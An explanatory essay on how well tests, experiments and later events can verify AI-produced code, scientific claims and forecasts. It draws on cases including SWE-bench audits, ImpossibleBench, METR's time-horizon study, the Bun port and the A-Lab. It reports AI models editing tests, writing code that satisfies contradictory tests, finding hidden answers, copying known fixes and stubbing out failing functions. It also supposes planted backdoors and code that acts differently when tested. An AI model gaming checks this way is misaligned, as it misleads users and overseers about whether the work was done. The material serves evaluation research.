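On one SymPy task, models often fixed the reported bug correctly but still failed the tests, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The tests covered three issues that the developers had fixed in a single pull request, but the task described only one of them.

### Correct code rejected and wrong code accepted

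SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude faulty tasks. OpenAI published it in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500. In a later audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks from this set that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these 138 tasks.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details specific to the developers' own solution. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, as in the SymPy task, the tests covered features missing from the description. Another 5.1% had other problems. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, it had already described a task in the original benchmark where a solution had to reproduce the exact wording of a warning, which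 the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

Faults like these mostly cause tests to reject correct code, which makes a model's score too low but doesn't make a patch that passes less trustworthy. The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model kept failing. Even if all the other tasks are sound, 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. Epoch AI had estimated 5% to 10%. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong code, because models would tend to pass those tasks, which would keep them out of the audit.

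OpenAI did count such tests when it audited SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Of the flagged tasks, AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 to be broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall. The main fault was tests that checked too little, so that an incomplete solution could pass, in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. The other broken tasks had overly strict tests, or descriptions that were incomplete or misleading. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

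The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes, but models may also have known the answers. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also probed three models from different companies, and each could reproduce some of the benchmark's fixes or task descriptions from memory. A model that remembers the answer may therefore pass an overly strict test that a good programmer's solution would fail.

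Models can also look up answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Even fair tests cover only part of what maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, want from a patch. In March 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

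The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. The adjusted rates were still an average of 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that pass the benchmark's tests.

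Only some of these patches were false acceptances. The maintainers could reject a patch for not fixing the issue, breaking other code, or having poor code quality. Only the first two reasons contradict the claim that the patch fixes the issue without breaking other code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also judged that more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality.

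The comparison put the models at a disadvantage in one way, because they had only one attempt, while human contributors can usually revise a patch after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and newer models may do better even without them.

METR also showed the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests. These covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI looked at the tasks that were hardest for a strong model. METR's sample included patches from weaker models, which fail many fair tests because their patches are wrong. METR's figure is also very uncertain because it is based on only 27 issues.

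### Passing by breaking the specification

SWE-bench hides its tests, but in everyday work a coding assistant can usually read the tests and keep changing the code until they pass. Its training may have rewarded it for doing so. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how models behave when passing the tests conflicts with doing the task. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, and alters the tests to contradict the description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime.

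A correct program fails a test that has been altered to contradict the specification, so a model that passes has violated the specification. Zhong and colleagues instructed the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. They also ran the developers' original solutions to the SWE-bench tasks against the altered tests, and removed any task whose original solution still passed.

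GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong expected result. Some models edited the tests. Others obeyed the instruction not to edit them, but wrote code that satisfied the tests without doing what the description asked.

The rate depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% with loose instructions and 1% with strict ones. With the same strict instructions, o3's rate was 33%. Allowing GPT-5 to hand a faulty task to a person reduced its rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

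These figures come from tasks that no honest solution can pass, so they don't measure how often a model cheats when it could do the job properly. The instructions ruled out assuming that a test was more up to date than a description it contradicted, although an engineer might otherwise reasonably assume this. A user who sees only that all the tests passed can't tell what the model did.

Newer models have shown similar behaviour. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or by using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some runs the model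 had found out about the hidden tests or the expected answer, so hiding the tests hadn't been enough. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

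METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The lowest may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve some of the tasks without cheating. The highest gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several especially informative long tasks. The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of runs. METR instead relied on the general trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

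### What the tests established in the Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Between 3 and 14 May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude, mostly a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, worked at once. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

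The port added about a million lines. Sumner read many of them, and other copies of Claude reviewed the changes, but he relied above all on Bun's existing test suite. On one version of Linux, the suite runs 60,624 tests containing 1,386,826 comparisons. All passed, and Sumner confirmed that the port hadn't skipped or deleted any.

The suite was more independent of the producer than most. It existed before the port, and it is in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions. But the AI agents could see which tests failed, and they kept changing the code until all the tests passed. The 1.4 million comparisons don't justify using the rule of three to put the failure rate at about two in a million at most, because the inputs weren't random or secret, and many of the comparisons belong to the same test.

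Selection pressure had caused trouble at an earlier stage. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, the model replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, and he had to change the instructions to stop this.

The tests showed that the new version behaved as expected in the situations they covered. By the time Sumner published his account in July, he knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. In one case, the model had translated a check word for word. The check also did necessary work, but Rust leaves that type of check out of the released program, so a feature that worked in development failed for some users. In another, the model had left in a temporary value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Evidently no test had reached this limit, though real projects did.

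The team later added checks that depended less on what its own developers had thought to test. Fuzzing ran Bun's parsers, which read formats such as JavaScript and CSS, 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. Bun also runs tests from Node.js, the older program it is meant to replace. When the stable Rust version came out on 20 August, Bun (2026) reported passing 403 of 415 tests for one networking module but only 22 of 110 for a debugging module. Many of these failures probably involve features that Bun has never supported, so they may not be errors in the port. They still show that software can pass every test in a suite while much of its behaviour goes unchecked.

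Ordinary use also provides evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has included the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own installation. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change, apart from a faster start on Linux. This is good evidence about the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses, but little evidence about the rest.

Some of the port's benefit doesn't depend on tests. Rust's compiler rejects whole classes of memory error before the program runs, much as a proof checker rejects an invalid step. In about 4% of the new code, the compiler can't fully rule out these errors.

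### How much independence a test adds

Anyone who believes the same incorrect leap-year rule that the function uses will probably write tests that it passes. How well a testing method avoids this problem depends on where the inputs come from and how each result is judged right or wrong.

| Method | Source of the inputs | What decides | Would it expose the fault in `is_leap`? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Another person or team | Results prepared in advance | Only if they include a year such as 1900 |
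| Property-based testing | A random generator | A rule that all correct outputs obey | Yes, with a suitable rule |
| Fuzzing | A random generator, often guided by which code each input reaches | Whether the program crashes or misuses memory | No, because the function never crashes |
| Differential testing | Usually a random generator | Agreement with another program | Yes, if the other program handles centuries correctly |
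| Tests by the same AI | The producer | The producer's own expected results | Probably not, if the AI has misunderstood the calendar |

*Hidden tests* stop a producer from fitting its code to particular inputs. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced the pass rate almost to zero, as expected, since a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer required by tests it can't see. Hiding the tests also lowered performance on the original tasks, because the models lost useful feedback. Zhong and colleagues found that letting models read the tests but not change them restored this performance, though some cheating remained. Hidden tests become less informative if a producer can submit repeatedly and see each verdict, because the verdicts gradually reveal what the tests require.

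*Property-based testing* checks a program's outputs against a general rule, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer for each input. For example, any 400 consecutive years include exactly 97 leap years. A tester can pick starting years at random and count the leap years that `is_leap` finds in the 400 years from each one. If `is_leap` wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year, it finds 100 every time, so the first test exposes the fault. A weak rule can let faulty programs pass. If a sorting program is only required to return its output in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The tester must also require that the output contains the same items as the input.

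In *differential testing*, two programs run on the same inputs, and if their outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong. Python's own leap-year function gives a different result from `is_leap` for 75 of the years from 1 to 9999. For a port such as Bun's, the old version can supply the expected result for any number of new inputs, although this also treats the old version's bugs as correct. Differential testing can't reveal a mistake that makes both programs give the same wrong output, so a second program from the same AI model is a weaker check than one with a different origin.

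Tests add the least assurance when the AI that wrote the code also wrote them. An AI that thinks every fourth year is a leap year may well write a test requiring `is_leap(1900)` to be `True`, although 1900 wasn't a leap year. Such tests still catch slips, such as typing 5 instead of 4, and they show a reader what the AI thought the code should do. *Mutation testing* measures how sensitive a test suite is by introducing small errors into the code and counting how many the tests catch, but it doesn't reveal a misunderstanding that the code and the tests share. An adversarial AI can also plant a fault and write tests that avoid it.

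### What the tests do not look for

Suppose a login program accepts the correct password for each account and rejects all others, except that one particular 64-bit number opens every account. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ 64-bit numbers. A test that tried 100 billion of them at random, as many inputs as were used to fuzz Bun's parsers, would have about a 1 in 184 million chance of finding the right one. Guided fuzzing can sometimes do much better by detecting when an input gets partway through a comparison, but someone who plants such a trigger can write it so that a partial match looks the same to the fuzzer as any other wrong input.

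The rule of three still holds here, because the program's failure rate on random inputs is tiny. But an attacker who knows the number can enter it deliberately. A proof that the program accepts only the correct password would rule out the trigger, because it would cover every input.

Tests can also miss things a program does besides producing its output. A sorting program might return every list in the right order and also send a copy to a stranger. It would still pass a test that checks only the returned list. A tester could check for network traffic, but they would have to think of it, and the program might behave differently when it detects a test. A more reliable precaution is to run the program without network access, which a sorting program doesn't need.

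## Scientific claims checked by experiment

Running code can't show that a drug works in patients or that a predicted crystal exists. Suppose an AI system claims that a certain compound kills a dangerous bacterium. Checking this takes five steps:

1. Somebody chooses the hypothesis, here that this compound kills this bacterium.
2. Somebody writes a protocol, which fixes the dose, the number of dishes, the untreated dishes for comparison and the result that will count as success.
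3. A person or an instrument takes the measurement, such as a count of surviving colonies.
4. An analysis turns the counts into a verdict.
5. Somebody reports what the verdict means and how it relates to earlier work.

If an AI system proposes a compound as an antibiotic, a lab can test it on bacteria, and whether they die doesn't depend on who proposed the compound or how persuasive the argument for it was. But an AI system that controls the protocol, analysis and report can still get a wrong claim accepted. It could choose a dose so high that almost anything would kill the bacteria, discard the dishes where colonies survived, or report one success and leave out nineteen failures. The system needn't intend to deceive anyone, because training that rewards positive results favours all of these practices.

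Experimental data may also misrepresent what happened in the experiment. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of laboratories run partly by AI, distinguishes the conditions a system ordered from those that occurred and those the instruments recorded. A robot may order 80 degrees while the heater reaches only 70. A change in the signal may come from the sample, from drift in the apparatus or from the measurement itself. Data can also go missing in a way that depends on the result. If failed samples tend to clog the instrument, for example, the remaining data will make the results look better than they were.

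### Screening 1,000 candidates

Even a well-run experiment sometimes passes a false claim by chance. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 compounds, of which 10 work. The experiment detects 80% of those that work (its *power*) and wrongly passes 5% of the others. It passes 8 real compounds and about 50 false ones, so only about 14% of those that pass are real. This applies the earlier formula for confidence after a pass to a case where few candidates are right to begin with.

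An independent repeat raises the share of real compounds among those that pass to about 72%, because on average 6.4 of the 8 real compounds and 2.5 of the 50 false ones pass again. The repeat covers only 58 compounds instead of 1,000, but the two rounds together miss more than a third of the real compounds in the original 1,000.

The 72% figure holds only if the second experiment's errors are unrelated to the first's. Some compounds glow or clump together in a way that looks like the desired effect every time. If these account for half of the false positives, repeating the same experiment leaves about 26 false compounds, and the share of real ones rises only to 20%. A measurement that relies on a different physical principle, which chemists call an *orthogonal* assay, would remove most of these false compounds. When Xu and colleagues recorded how 28 research systems had confirmed their results,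 they counted orthogonal assays separately from repeats.

The way data are analysed can mislead as much as the way they are measured. If the AI system tries five unrelated ways of analysing each compound's data and reports whichever one gives a positive result, the false positive rate rises from 5% to 23%. About 224 false compounds then pass the first round, and only about 4% of all the compounds that pass are real. A reader who sees only one analysis per compound can't tell that the system tried four others.

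### The A-Lab's new materials

The best-documented failure of analysis in an AI-run laboratory happened at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the lab's system, which makes inorganic powders with little human help. The system tried to make compounds listed as stable or nearly stable in the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each compound. Robots mixed the ingredients, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction.

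In powder X-ray diffraction, X-rays scatter off the atoms in a powder and produce a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. To identify the product, an analyst calculates the pattern that a proposed structure would produce and adjusts the structure's details until the pattern fits the measurement as closely as possible, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. The A-Lab used machine-learning models and automated refinement for this analysis. If the target made up less than half of the product, the system tried another recipe. In 17 days, the A-Lab reportedly made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets.

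Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined these compounds, plus two made with human help, and concluded that none was new. Some were already known, and the A-Lab had misidentified most of the others. About two thirds were probably known compounds in which two elements share the same positions in the crystal at random. The database had predicted ordered versions, in which each element has its own positions. An ordered version could count as a new material, but only if someone showed that the order existed.

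The Materials Project represents every compound as ordered, and the A-Lab simulated its targets' diffraction patterns from the same computed structures, so both the prediction and the check could be wrong if the product was disordered. Diffraction also may not distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one, because two elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter X-rays almost equally. Leeman and colleagues also criticise looking only for a match with the target, which is weak evidence until the analyst has tried to explain the pattern with known compounds, including leftover ingredients.

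Repeated attempts made a false acceptance more likely for each target. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes, or about six per target, and by its own count 30% of them succeeded.

The A-Lab team published a correction in January 2026 (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*). They say they intended "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, upholding 36 and finding 4 inconclusive. Reviewers for *Nature* checked the reanalysis.

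The correction doesn't settle whether Leeman and colleagues were right about what the A-Lab made, because the two groups define success differently. The A-Lab team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while their critics regard it as a different material, often one already known. But the critics have largely won the argument over the original headline claim. The surviving claim is that the system made 36 of 57 targets, by a generous definition of "made", which is still a considerable feat for a robot.

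A stricter test has since given a much lower success rate. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or close to it. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week, and compared ordered and disordered models with the diffraction patterns:

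| Result | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| Formed a predicted ordered structure | 6 |
| Formed a different ordered structure at the same composition | 2 |
| Formed a disordered version of the prediction | 10 |
| Formed another mixed crystal or separated into several compounds | 12 |
| Not the predicted structure, and not identified | 4 |

Only three of the six in the first row were clearly new compounds; two were already known, and one had a structure known from a neighbouring composition. The known ones passed the first screening because the databases' labels are incomplete. The Materials Project had marked one as "theoretical" even though the main catalogue of experimental structures included it. Microsoft's MatterGen, a generative model for materials, also proposed a compound that chemists had already made in disordered form in 1971.

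The definition of success still mattered in the stricter study. One of the three new compounds, GdPt₂Ge, didn't form the structure predicted by the database the team had selected it from. The team counted it as a success because another database had predicted the structure that did form. With enough databases, some matches like this will happen by chance.

The success rate for one list of predictions is a poor guide to the rate for another. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a single well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15 sulfides and selenides.

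### The enzyme system Claude found

A dispute that began in September 2026 is mainly about who found something first and how, unlike the A-Lab dispute, in which experts disagreed about what was in the powder. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic described the finding as autonomous, with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

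*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in 21 hours. They picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20. In viruses that infect bacteria, one copy found a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to the gene for a reverse transcriptase. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, so the claimed discovery was the arrangement around it, which Anthropic named ART.

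People then did the laboratory work. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes two checks. Anthropic's team reanalysed data other researchers had published in 2022 on a virus that infects bacteria, and found many small RNA molecules from the repeats. The team also put the repeats into the bacterium *E. coli* and again found small RNAs. The first check is more independent, because the people who collected the data had never heard of ART.

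Both checks support the claim that cells copy the repeats into RNA. They don't show that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs, or that the system could edit genes. Cells make RNA from many stretches of DNA with no known function, so this result alone is weak evidence of a useful mechanism. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the finding preliminary but said it might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told Scripps News that the results were very interesting but didn't demonstrate gene editing (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

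Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. He told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that his team had identified the sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons". He considers them retrons, a known type of genetic element, and says they are nothing like CRISPR. His team had used Claude extensively and given it access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and emails with collaborators.

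Mestre suggests that Anthropic's scientists may already have known about the sequences and steered Claude towards them. He thinks it less likely that Anthropic used his data, and admits he can't prove that it did. A simpler possibility is that two searches of the same public databases found the same pattern. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* notes that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

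No experiment on the virus can settle this, because the virus would have the same DNA in all three cases. Evidence about priority would have to come from dated manuscripts, the instructions Claude received and records of its training data. Anthropic holds most of those instructions and records. Anyone can confirm from the public sequences that the repeats exist. If Claude had no access to Mestre's work during the search, that work is also an unplanned replication of this part of the claim.

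### How accurate Kosmos's statements were

The two disputes suggest that AI systems are more reliable when they describe data than when they explain what the data mean. The evaluation of Kosmos, an AI research system from the company Edison Scientific, gives some numbers. In a single run, Kosmos reads around 1,500 papers, writes tens of thousands of lines of analysis code and produces a report. For *Kosmos* (2025), the paper that introduced it, scientists checked 102 statements from three such reports:

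| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation, combining several findings | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

To check a data-analysis statement, the evaluator had to attempt the analysis independently in Python and mark the statement as supported, refuted or unsure. The numbers didn't have to match exactly. For literature statements, the evaluator searched for published support, and for interpretations, judged whether the interpretation of the results was correct, without doing new analysis.

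A data-analysis statement could pass this check and still be false, because the evaluators used the same data as Kosmos. Mislabelled samples, for example, would have led both to the same wrong answer. The literature check may have been too harsh, since evaluators had to mark a claim "refuted" if the literature didn't support it, even if the claim was true but unpublished. With only 19 interpretations, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

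Even so, the gap matters because people usually want the interpretations from a research report. If a conclusion depends on one statement of each of the three types, and their errors are unrelated, all three statements are right only 41% of the time.

### What 71 patients could show about rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Testing the drug didn't require anyone to trust either choice. In a phase 2a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, investigators randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or to one of three dosing schedules of the drug for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was receiving the drug.

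The trial's main purpose was to assess safety. Twelve of the 17 patients on placebo had at least one adverse event, as did 15 of the 18 on the highest daily dose. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. By the same rule of three used in software testing, a side effect that none of the 54 patients on the drug had could still affect about one patient in 18.

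The result that attracted attention was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath. It usually declines in this disease. These were the average changes over 12 weeks:

| Group | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day (18 patients) | +98.4 ml | 10.9 to 185.9 ml |
| Placebo (17 patients) | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to 75.6 ml |

The difference is about 119 ml. Half the width of each group's interval is roughly twice its standard error, so the standard errors are about 45 and 49 ml. Combining them gives a standard error for the difference of √(45² + 49²), or about 66 ml, and a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −10 to 250 ml. The trial is therefore compatible with a large benefit, and just barely compatible with no benefit.

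The trial also tested three dosing schedules, and the headline figure comes from the one with the best result. If the drug did nothing and each schedule had a separate 5% chance of appearing to work, at least one would appear to work 14% of the time. The shared placebo group changes this figure a little. These problems are normal for a phase 2a trial, which exists to decide whether a larger trial is worthwhile. The results seem good enough to justify one, but they can't show that rentosertib prolongs life, and a single drug can't show that AI-designed drugs do better than others.

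The design is nevertheless much harder for a producer to influence than the A-Lab's. Random assignment stops anyone from choosing healthier patients to receive the drug, and blinding limits the effect of expectations on the measurements. Insilico sponsored the trial, so readers still have to trust the company and its investigators to have followed the protocol and reported all the data.

### When the cheap measure passes and the patient does not benefit

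Lung capacity is a *surrogate measure*, which stands in for an outcome that takes longer to observe, such as survival. Surrogates make experiments faster and cheaper, but a treatment can improve the surrogate without improving the outcome.

The standard example of an easy check that misled doctors comes from the treatment of heart attack survivors. Survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial admitted only patients whose heartbeats had improved on one of the drugs, then randomly gave them either that drug or a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported 63 deaths among 755 patients on two of the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate,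 even though they had improved the heartbeat of every patient in the trial.

The irregular beats were a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs stopped them without repairing the damage. The drugs could also cause dangerous rhythms of their own. An AI system that searches millions of molecules for the best score on a laboratory test is especially likely to pick ones that improve a measurement without helping the patient, because it selects whatever raises the score. A molecule might bind strongly to a protein in a dish but never reach the diseased organ, or bind just as strongly to a protein that the patient needs.

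Materials research uses surrogates too. Databases rank compounds by their computed stability at absolute zero, which is much cheaper than making them. Within the narrow range of stabilities that the A-Lab tested, Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear relation between a compound's computed stability and whether the lab managed to make it. Eleven of the 17 failures involved reactions that were too slow, and the stability calculation doesn't cover reaction speed.

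More direct measures usually take longer and cost more:

| Experiment | Typical delay | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of existing data | Hours (21 for Claude's search) | Computing | Whether the pattern has any function |
| Making a powder with robots | Hours per recipe (about 21 recipes a day at the A-Lab) | Robots, furnaces, instruments | Whether the analysis identified it correctly |
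| Making an alloy by hand | Days, or over a week with long heating | Skilled labour, metals | Whether it is useful |
| Test in cells or bacteria | Days to weeks | Laboratory staff, materials | Whether the effect occurs in a living person |
| Small trial in patients | About two years for rentosertib, from first dose to publication | Clinics, monitoring | Rare harms, size of the benefit, survival |
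| Large trial that measures survival | Several years | Often tens of millions of dollars | Effects in other kinds of patient |

Moore and colleagues (2018) estimated that the main trials behind new US drug approvals in 2015 and 2016 cost a median of $19 million each. AI can propose drug candidates far faster than anyone can fund such trials. Developers therefore have to reject most candidates using cheap measures and rely on the expensive final trial to reveal whatever those measures missed.

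### Taking steps out of the producer's hands

In each of the three cases, the producer or the organisation behind it controlled some of the steps:

| Step | A-Lab | ART | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Computed databases, filtered by the team | Claude, after instructions from Anthropic | Insilico's AI and scientists |
| Protocol | AI models, within limits set by the team | Anthropic's scientists | Insilico and doctors |
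| Measurement | Robots and a diffractometer | Anthropic's scientists, plus data from outside researchers | Clinics, without knowing who took the drug |
| Analysis | AI models, later the team by hand | Anthropic | Insilico and the investigators |
| Report | The A-Lab team | Anthropic | Insilico and the investigators, after peer review |

Letting an AI system choose the hypothesis does little harm, as long as the reader knows how many it tried. The protocol, measurement and analysis need more protection.

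A *blind prediction contest* protects all three. The best known is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has tested predictions of protein shapes every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not published, or are about to measure. They release only each protein's sequence of building blocks. Teams submit up to five predicted shapes per protein by a deadline, and independent assessors compare these with the measured shapes.

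The main score, GDT, is an average of four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of building blocks that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their measured positions when the predicted and measured shapes are overlaid. The other percentages use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If the four percentages are 80, 90, 98 and 100, the score is 92. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 in 2020. The result convinced many biologists almost at once because nobody could have fitted the predictions to unpublished answers.

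CASP, like Freivalds's test, works because the producer has to commit to an answer before seeing what it will be checked against. The limit of five models also prevents unlimited retries. The contest measures a method's accuracy on a sample of proteins, so a prediction for a new protein can still be wrong, especially if that protein is unlike those in the sample. If a structure leaks beforehand, CASP can no longer guarantee that predictions for that protein were made without seeing the answer. Leaks may become harder to prevent as more laboratories, like Mestre's, give AI systems access to their unpublished files.

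*Preregistration* requires researchers to publish the protocol and the criteria for success before they collect data, which leaves much less room to try several outcomes and report the best. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large US-funded trials of ways to prevent or treat heart disease. Before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit in their main outcome, compared with only 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things changed over the same period, including the standard of ordinary care, so registration may not explain the whole drop. If the A-Lab team had published definitions of "new" and "made" in advance, critics could have challenged them before the robots started.

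Preregistration is less effective if the producer can run the experiment privately first and register it only if it works. An AI system with its own robots could do this cheaply. The remedy is to log every run in a record that the system can't alter, which would also show how many hypotheses it had tested.

Outside researchers who replicate an experiment carry out the protocol, measurement and analysis themselves, but this is slow. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. After eight years, it had completed 50 experiments from 23 of them. Errington and colleagues, who ran the project, reported in 2021 that the repeated effects were typically 85% smaller than the originals. The papers described none of the 193 experiments in enough detail for the team to design a repeat without asking the original researchers. Automated laboratories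 could provide more detail, because software can log every temperature and quantity.

Replicators also need to avoid repeating the original mistakes. A second laboratory that analysed the A-Lab's powders with the A-Lab's software would probably have confirmed its claims. Leeman and colleagues found the errors by analysing the published data in a different way, without making any new powders.

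## Predictions checked by later events

No experiment can show today whether a company will go public by next spring. Someone who gets a probability from an AI system has to wait and see. In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament for AI systems that included the question of whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement, a step towards selling shares to the public, before 15 March. A question like this goes through four stages:

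1. Somebody writes the question, with a deadline and rules for deciding the answer. The rules have to cover awkward cases, such as a draft that the company files confidentially.
2. The forecaster commits to a probability, say 10%, while the answer is still open.
3. After the deadline, or once the event has happened, somebody rules that the answer is yes or no. This is the *resolution*.
4. A formula turns the probability and the resolution into a score.

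An AI can't fit its forecast to an outcome that doesn't exist yet, so this check is hard to cheat. But a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. If an event happens after a forecast of 10%, the forecaster may have been wrong, or this may have been the one time in ten. Forecasts of 90% and 60% both look good if the event happens, and the outcome favours the first by only 3 to 2.

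Checking forecasts against later events gives a clear result only over a long series, and that result is about the forecaster's reliability. Anyone who has to act on the next forecast before the event happens is relying on the forecaster's record. So this check doesn't remove the need to trust the forecaster, though it can give good reasons to.

### A score that rewards honesty

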